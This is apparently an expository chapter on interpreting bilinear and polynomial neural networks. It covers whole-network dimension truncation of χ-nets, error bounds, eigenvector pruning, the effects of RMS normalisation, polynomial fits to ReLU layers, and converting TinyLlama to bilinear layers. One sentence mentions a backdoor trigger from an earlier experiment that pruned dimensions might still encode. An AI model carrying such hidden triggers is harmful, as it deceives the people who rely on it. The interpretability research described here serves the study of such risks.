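Subtraction also needs enough numerical precision. In some of Convy and Whaley's models, parts of size 10,000 cancelled to leave scores between 0 and 1. Rounding a number of that size can introduce an error of up to 0.0005 in single precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the error can reach 32, which is far larger than the scores. A program that separates such parts should therefore use higher precision than the network may need.

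### Reducing the dimensions between layers

Dooms and colleagues keep all the trees and reduce the dimension of the vectors that pass between layers. Their method builds on the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size. Keeping the r largest gives the best rank-r approximation in the Frobenius norm. *When AI meets quantum information* (2026), a review, describes this truncation as the basic tool for compressing tensor networks, which store a huge tensor as many small connected ones. A χ-net is a tree-shaped tensor network.

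Applying SVD to each layer separately can keep the wrong dimensions. Suppose a bilinear layer outputs 10x₁² and x₂², and a final linear map multiplies the first by 0.01 and the second by 1. The network computes 0.1x₁² + x₂². In the bilinear layer alone, the first output seems ten times as important as the second, but keeping only that one would leave 0.1x₁² and drop x₂², the term with the larger coefficient in the network's output.

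The algorithm of Dooms and colleagues ranks dimensions by their weight in the whole network instead. It symmetrises every layer and then performs three steps.

1. **Orthogonalise**, from the input to the output. Flatten each layer's interaction tensor into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs. Factor this matrix as RQ, where the rows of Q are perpendicular and have length 1. Q becomes the new layer, and R moves into both inputs of the next layer. The network's function stays the same, and the last linear map ends up with everything that is not orthogonal.
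2. **Diagonalise**, from the output to the input. For each connection between layers, compute a matrix G that records how much of the network's squared norm passes through each direction. At the last connection, G is UᵀU, where U is the final linear map. Each earlier G follows from the next one: (Gᵢ)ⱼₘ = Σ fₖⱼₙ (Gᵢ₊₁)ₖₗ fₗₘₙ, where f is the orthogonalised layer between the two connections, its first index is the output, and the sum runs over k, l and n. The eigenvectors of G are the new dimensions, and their eigenvalues rank them.
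3. **Truncate.** Keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues at each connection, and multiply them into the layers on both sides.

In the example, R is diagonal with entries 10 and 1. Moving it into the final map changes that map from (0.01, 1) to (0.1, 1). The matrix G then has rows (0.01, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), with eigenvalues 1.01 and 0. One dimension can therefore be dropped without error, as expected for a network with only one output, although the layer alone appeared to need both.

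Each layer appears many times in the unfolded tree, but symmetry makes G the same for every copy, so the algorithm computes it once per layer. For a layer with h dimensions, time grows as h⁴ and memory as h³. One flattened layer has about 17 million entries at h = 256 and would have 69 billion at h = 4,096. Dooms and colleagues expect memory to be the main limit for wide models.

### What the error bound guarantees

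Cutting dimensions at one connection amounts to applying a projection P₁ to the network's full tensor T. For two projections,

T − P₁P₂T = (T − P₁T) + P₁(T − P₂T).

The two parts on the right are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add, and applying P₁ cannot make the second part longer. The total squared error is therefore at most the sum of the squared errors that each cut would cause alone. The same argument extends to any number of cuts.

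A χ-net with L layers has 2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1 projections in its unfolded tree, counting every copy of a connection. The relative error in the Frobenius norm stays below ε if the eigenvalues dropped at each connection sum to at most ε²/(2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1) of that connection's total. For an error of 10%, this limit is 1/1,500 of the total with three layers and about 1/205,000 with ten.

Dooms and colleagues write this condition with the squared Frobenius norm of G, which is the sum of its squared eigenvalues. But the eigenvalues of G are already squared singular values, and the proof requires their plain sum. The difference can be large. If G has one eigenvalue of 1 and ten of 0.1, the ten small ones make up half of the plain sum but only 9% of the sum of squares.

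In the example, the input x₁ accounts for 0.01 of the total squared norm of 1.01. Dropping it leaves x₂² and causes a relative error of just under 10%. The bound gives 14% because it counts the dropped input twice, once for each copy of the input. Even when the error in the weights is small, the truncated network can fail completely on a particular input. For (10, 0), the correct output is 10, but the truncated network gives 0.

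For a three-layer χ-net, the error in the output can be as large as the error in the tensor times ‖(1, x)‖⁸. That factor is 16 for an input of norm 1 and 10,000 for an input of norm 3. The guarantee therefore weakens as the norm of the input grows, as does the bound for cuts by degree.

The Gram recursion makes it possible to calculate the actual error in the tensor instead of only bounding it. As Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out, the difference between two networks' tensors is itself a tensor. Its squared norm follows from three inner products,

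⟨χ, χ⟩ − 2⟨χ, χ′⟩ + ⟨χ′, χ′⟩,

where χ′ is the truncated network. For very small errors, rounding gets in the way again. A relative error of 0.01% changes the squared norm by one part in 100 million, which is less than single precision can resolve.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested difference tensors on house-number classifiers. They subtracted a checkpoint trained on the digits 0 to 8 from a later checkpoint that had also learned 9. They then compared the difference with a separately trained model. The similarity between the two fell when they retrained that model without 9s and recovered when they put the 9s back, so the difference had isolated something specific to 9.

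The error can be sizeable even when the similarity score is high. If two networks have a similarity of s, the relative error after the best rescaling is √(1 − s²), so a similarity of 0.99 gives an error of 14%, and 0.9 gives 44%.

### How much the χ-net could lose

Dooms and colleagues applied the algorithm to their three-layer house-number classifier, which had an accuracy of about 85%. They could remove about 70% of the dimensions between layers without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop. This fits the earlier finding that the whole-network algorithm gives far fewer effective dimensions than layer-by-layer SVD, both going into each layer and coming out of layer 3 (5.7 against 229.2 for the latter).

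Part of this contrast comes from how the measure treats particular dimensions. The network has only ten output scores, so at most ten dimensions can matter after the last layer, whatever the network has learned. At the first two connections, the constant 1 accounts for most of the norm, which lowers the effective number of dimensions. Without the constant, Dooms and colleagues find about 14 effective dimensions for all layers, which they suggest reflects the complexity of the dataset. This is still a small share of the 256 dimensions, consistent with the finding that removing 90% does little harm.

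The loss dipped after Dooms and colleagues had removed about 90% of the dimensions, instead of rising steadily throughout. They are unsure why. One hypothesis is that the network has a core that generalises and a long tail of spurious correlations. Removing part of the tail may upset a balance, while removing all of it helps.

Even when test accuracy doesn't change, the removed dimensions might matter for inputs that the test set lacks, such as images with the black-diamond trigger from the earlier backdoor experiment.

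The truncated network is still a stack of three bilinear layers with a constant input, so it can contain terms of every degree up to 8. Even a single dimension besides the constant is enough for this, as the scalar networks show. The algorithm makes each tree smaller without reducing the number of trees, so reducing their number requires an additional cut by degree or by layer.

Dooms and colleagues tested the algorithm only on a network without skip connections. In such a network, one can rotate the dimensions at each connection independently and undo the rotation in the next layer. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note that a residual stream prevents these independent rotations, because it carries the same coordinates through all the layers. Writing the skip connection as extra hidden units restores the χ-net form. But the skip connection carries every direction forward at full size, so a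 direction is negligible only if the output map and all later layers barely depend on it. How far a trained residual network could shrink is an open question.

### Removing small eigenvectors in one layer

Pearce and colleagues use a simpler method to drop terms within a single bilinear layer. An output, such as the score for one digit, is a sum of eigenvector terms λ(v·x)², and they keep only the terms with the largest |λ|. The error is at most the largest dropped |λ| times ‖x‖², because the eigenvectors are perpendicular.

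The actual error can be close to that limit. The example layer has eigenvalues −3.85 and 2.85, so keeping one term means dropping the term with eigenvalue 2.85. At the input (2, 1), the layer's output is 14, with 14.16 from the dropped term and −0.16 from the kept one. The error is therefore 14.16, and the limit is 14.27. As with the other cuts, the best approximation of the weights can be the wrong one for a particular input.

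In trained models with one bilinear layer that classify handwritten digits, dropping all but a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by only about 0.01%. The first few eigenvectors had a similar effect in models of different widths, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, reduced the number of eigenvectors that mattered. In the toy task of recognising images similar to a hidden target, one eigenvector was enough.

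The results for language models are weaker. Pearce and colleagues examined one layer about two thirds of the way through each of three transformers, and approximated the activity of features from sparse autoencoders. With one eigenvector, the approximation had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the actual activity. With two, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features, but a correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variance unexplained. They measured these correlations only on inputs where the feature was active, and report that correlations are generally lower on other inputs.

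The outcome also depends on the features. When Pearce and colleagues trained an autoencoder 16 times as long, the average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error barely improved. A low correlation may therefore be due to poorly trained features rather than a complicated layer.

This method ranks eigenvectors by one layer's weights, so it ignores how later layers change the error. Suppose a cut in the first layer of the two-layer scalar network changes h₁ from 4 to 4.1 at x = 2. The second layer then adds 0.2 × 4.1² instead of 0.2 × 4², so the error grows from 0.1 to 0.262. Pearce and colleagues suggest that the weights left out of a circuit could be used to prove limits on a layer's output. In a deep network, such a limit would also have to include how the error grows through every later layer.

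## Does the expansion survive normalisation and ordinary activation functions?

A bilinear layer's output grows with the square of its input, and every further layer squares it again. In the three-layer scalar network with weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, an input of 10 gives an output of 61,620, and an input of 20 gives 9,810,900, about 159 times as much. Doubling the input to a stack of ReLU layers without biases would only double the output. This growth makes deep bilinear stacks unstable to train, because slightly larger activations can produce far larger outputs and gradients. Gated layers such as SwiGLU have the same problem because they also multiply two functions of their input. The usual remedy is to normalise the activations before each layer.

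### What RMS normalisation does to the paths

RMS normalisation, a common choice in current language models, divides a vector h with d entries by its root mean square, s = √(‖h‖²/d). The layer usually reads the rescaled vector, while the skip connection carries the original one. A bilinear layer without biases then computes

h + B(h/s, h/s) = h + B(h, h)/s².

A path therefore picks up a factor of 1/s² each time it uses the layer. These factors take the place of the marker variables that earlier sorted terms by layer, with tₗ = 1/sₗ². For two layers, the output is

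x + B₁(x, x)/s₁² + B₂(x, x)/s₂² + 2B₂(x, B₁(x, x))/(s₁²s₂²) + B₂(B₁(x, x), B₁(x, x))/(s₁⁴s₂²).

This would be a polynomial if s₁ and s₂ were constants, but both depend on x. One can record their values for one input and hold them fixed, as Elhage and colleagues did with attention patterns. The terms then add up to the network's output for that input, but generally not for other inputs.

Suppose the two-layer scalar network occupies the first coordinate of a two-coordinate stream, and the second coordinate holds a number c that no layer reads or changes. The value of c still affects the root mean square s, because s² = (h² + c²)/2, where h is now the first coordinate. The table shows how much the first coordinate's terms can shift at x = 2.

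| | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 2 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Normalised, c = 0 | 2 | 1.178 | 0.178 | 0.044 | 3.4 |
| Normalised, c = 4 | 2 | 0.277 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 2.293 |

The terms above degree 2 contribute 33% of the output without normalisation. With normalisation, they contribute 6.5% when c = 0 and 0.7% when c = 4. So information that no path uses can change how much each path contributes.

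Normalisation also makes the layers' share of the output shrink as x grows, whereas without it their share would grow. With c = 0 and any positive x, the two layers add exactly 1 and 0.4, so the network computes x + 1.4. The layers supply 93% of the output at x = 0.1 but 6.5% at x = 20. Holding s₁ and s₂ at their values for x = 2 gives a polynomial that matches the network at x = 2, but at x = 20 it gives 760 instead of 21.4.

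Some of the structure survives normalisation. Each tree keeps the same weights for every input, and only the factor multiplying it changes. If two trees use each layer the same number of times as each other, they share the same factor, so normalisation never changes their relative sizes. But a statement such as "the cubic terms supply 5% of the output" holds only for one input, or as an average over many.

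If the layers have biases, normalisation also shifts the balance between terms of different degree within each layer. If a layer computes (Lh/s + b) ⊙ (Rh/s + c), where b and c are its biases, the interaction term has a factor of 1/s², the linear terms have 1/s, and the constant term has none. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* describes how, in polynomial layers generally, normalisation divides each part by the token's norm raised to the degree of that part. Scaling up the whole stream does not change the balance, because h/s stays the same. But if the norm grows because of coordinates that the layer does not read, the interaction term shrinks fastest and the constant term does not shrink. The paper's theorem that a sufficiently wide stack of L quadratic layers can represent every polynomial of degree up to 2ᴸ assumes no normalisation.

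### Ways to keep the polynomial

The simplest solution is to leave normalisation out. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues report that removing it from a one-layer language model had no effect on validation loss, but they describe their ablations as superficial, and a single layer does not have the growth problem of a deep stack.

During training, the χ-net divides by an average over many examples instead of each example's own norm. Because Dooms and colleagues fold this average into the weights afterwards, the expansion holds for every input.

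The drawback is that the χ-net no longer controls unusually large inputs. If an input's activations are 10% larger than average, a degree-8 term is 1.1⁸, or about 2.1, times its usual size. In a ten-layer network, the degree-1,024 term would be about 10⁴² times its usual size. The deepest χ-net that Dooms and colleagues report has four layers, so it is unclear whether a fixed average would be enough for a much deeper one.

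The two-layer language model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues has no normalisation between layers. Just before the output matrix, the model divides every token's stream by one number, the root mean square of the first token's stream. Everything before that division is an exact polynomial. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's stream depends on that token alone. The divisor is therefore the same for all texts that begin with the same token, and their output scores are a polynomial divided by that constant.

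The division leaves the paths' relative contributions to each score unchanged. It also preserves the ranking of possible next tokens, though it makes the probability distribution sharper or flatter. But it does not limit growth from one layer to the next. The model has only two layers of bilinear attention, which already produce terms of degree 25, and its successful training is little evidence of whether deeper stacks would train.

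Riggs's larger models keep ordinary RMS normalisation. In the discussion of *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs writes that this normalisation can be treated as a tensor network, but leaves the explanation to forthcoming work. Riggs says that the models' normalisation of queries and keys in their attention layers cannot be treated the same way, so a small part of each model is not a tensor network.

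A little algebra shows how much structure RMS normalisation can preserve in a stack of bilinear layers without biases. Since s² = ‖h‖²/d is itself a quadratic polynomial, and normalising both inputs of a layer divides by s² with no square root left over, the network is a ratio of two polynomials. After one layer it is

(‖x‖²x/d + B(x, x)) / (‖x‖²/d).

If the stream so far is N/q, the next layer has the numerator ‖N‖²N/d + qB(N, N) and the denominator q‖N‖²/d. Both can be expanded exactly, and the result holds for every nonzero input.

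With normalisation, degree no longer has its simple meaning. In the numerator of the one-layer formula, the direct path has degree 3 and the interaction term has degree 2. The numerator's highest degree triples with each layer instead of doubling. With biases, the formula is no longer a ratio of polynomials, because they leave single factors of s, which contain square roots. Normalised bilinear attention has the same problem because it multiplies three copies of the source token's vector.

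### Fitting polynomials to ordinary layers

Most trained models also have activation functions that no polynomial can reproduce exactly. Belrose and Rigg therefore look for the polynomial that minimises the mean squared error in approximating a layer on Gaussian inputs. For a linear fit to a function f, ordinary least squares gives the coefficients Cov[x]⁻¹Cov[x, f(x)] and a constant that makes the fit's average output equal that of f.

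Estimating these covariances would normally require many samples. With Gaussian inputs, the value y that enters a neuron's activation function φ is also Gaussian, and a result called Stein's lemma gives

Cov(φ(y), xⱼ) = Cov(y, xⱼ) E[φ′(y)].

The right-hand side requires only an average over the single variable y, and this average has an explicit formula for ReLU and for GELU, a smooth alternative. For a quadratic fit, Belrose and Rigg add every product xⱼxₖ as an extra input. They prove that the averages needed for this fit also reduce to averages over one variable. The same derivation covers gated layers, because the inputs to the two factors are jointly Gaussian.

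If y is standard normal, the best linear fit to the ReLU function max(0, y) is 0.40 + 0.5y, which explains 73% of the variance. The best quadratic fit, 0.20 + 0.5y + 0.20y², explains 97%. The fit is much worse for a neuron that is rarely active. For example, max(0, y − 2) is above zero for 2.3% of inputs, and the best quadratic explains 35% of its variance. A good fit on one network may therefore not carry over to another whose neurons are mostly inactive.

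Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They measured the fit on artificial inputs drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, one for each digit, with the same means and covariances as the real images. At the end of training, the quadratic approximation still explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Even an unexplained share of 5%, however, corresponds to a typical error of 22% of the output's standard deviation.

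During training, the share of variance that the linear fit missed began to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept rising until about step 4,000, while the quadratic fit stayed nearly constant. Belrose and Rigg interpret this as a phase in which the network learns mostly quadratic features. This agrees with what Rende and colleagues found in transformers, which learned low orders first.

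To check that the fits captured what the network uses, Belrose and Rigg removed up to ten directions from every test image, starting with those most important in the linear approximation. Removing four reduced the ReLU network's accuracy to below 50%. Removing all ten from the 784-dimensional images left it near chance, although people could still read the digits. This is better evidence than the fit alone because it tests the original network on altered real images.

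The quadratic fits in these experiments were only partly closed-form. The 784 pixels give 307,720 distinct products of two pixels, whose covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg therefore solved for the coefficients using standard normal inputs, where the matrix is diagonal, and then adjusted them by gradient descent on the mixture. They consider degree 2 the practical limit for layers with tens of thousands of dimensions. They report no experiments on gated layers, the kind most language models use.

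### When approximate layers are composed

If every layer of a deep residual network had a good quadratic approximation, the approximations would form a bilinear network with biases, and its paths could be expanded as before. But each approximate layer would receive inputs that earlier approximations had distorted.

In a scalar network where every layer adds max(0, h) to h, a stream that starts at 1 doubles at each layer, to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The table shows the error after replacing every ReLU with a quadratic. In the first row, all layers use the fit above, which assumes inputs of typical size 1. In the second row, each layer has its own fit, scaled to the exact size of its input.

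| Error after layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fit in every layer | −5% | −6% | +9% | +77% | +531% |
| Fit rescaled for each layer | −5% | −10% | −14% | −18% | −22% |

When every layer uses the same quadratic fit, the stream soon leaves the range where the quadratic resembles a ReLU, and the squared term dominates. Rescaling prevents this, but the error still accumulates, partly because the errors here have the same sign at every layer. In a wide network, errors from different layers might partly cancel. If they were independent and later layers did not amplify them, a sum of updates that each missed 5% of the variance would also miss about 5%.

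Belrose and Rigg left deep networks and transformers to future work, so it is not known which case better describes their method. The jet expansions described earlier do approximate whole language models, but they expand around the activations of a particular input instead of using one polynomial for all inputs.

*NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to measuring how errors compound. The method replaces each activation function in a trained multilayer network with a Taylor polynomial around zero and multiplies out the result layer by layer. The paper examines the error at each layer in networks trained with and without weight constraints. The Taylor polynomials are accurate only for small inputs, and the constraints help keep the inputs small. The activation function must have derivatives at zero, which rules out ReLU.

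The number of coefficients also grows quickly. *nn2poly* (2024), which describes a software package for the method, explains that expanding an activation to order q turns a polynomial of degree Q into one of degree Q × q. Three hidden layers expanded to order 3 therefore give degree 27, and a polynomial of that degree in only ten input variables can have about 348 million coefficients. Morala and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and two tabular datasets, using networks without skip connections, so their results do not show how errors compound in a transformer.

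Errors in the layers affect high-degree paths most, because a path of degree d contains d − 1 applications of B and their errors compound. If an approximation makes every layer's weights 5% too large, a degree-4 path is 16% too large and a degree-32 path is about four and a half times its correct size. The approximate network's output could therefore be nearly right while its high-degree paths were badly wrong, if those paths contributed little to the output.

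### Converting a model by further training

Fine-tuning avoids some of this problem because it adjusts all layers together, so later layers can compensate for changes in earlier ones. The TinyLlama conversion mentioned at the start used the function y·sigmoid(βy), which is the model's original Swish function at β = 1 and becomes y/2 at β = 0. Swish is y/2 plus a term that is the same for y and −y, so lowering β to zero removes that term and leaves a bilinear layer.

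In an earlier version of the experiment, Pearce and colleagues tried either setting β to zero immediately or lowering it gradually. Both runs used about 105 million tokens of web text and reached the same loss. They then continued training one of the converted models.

| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original TinyLlama | none | 2.559 |
| Bilinear version | 105 million | 2.450 |
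| Bilinear version | 500 million | 2.354 |
| TinyLlama with Swish kept | 105 million | 2.294 |

It is fairer to compare the bilinear version with the fine-tuned copy that kept Swish than with the original TinyLlama. The bilinear version had a lower loss than the original, but this is misleading because the original had been trained on a different mix of text. Its loss was 0.156 higher than the fine-tuned copy's after 105 million tokens and 0.060 higher after 500 million, which corresponds to about 6% higher perplexity. The copy had stopped improving by 105 million tokens, while the bilinear version was still improving at 500 million. The longer run needed a single graphics processor and about one six-thousandth of the 3 trillion tokens used in TinyLlama's original training.

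The conversion changes only the MLPs, so TinyLlama still has softmax attention and RMS normalisation. Its paths therefore sum exactly to its output only if the attention patterns and norms are fixed at their values for one input. Pearce and colleagues also warn that the fine-tuning may alter the model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably, and they recommend using the bilinear version itself instead of treating it as a guide to the original.
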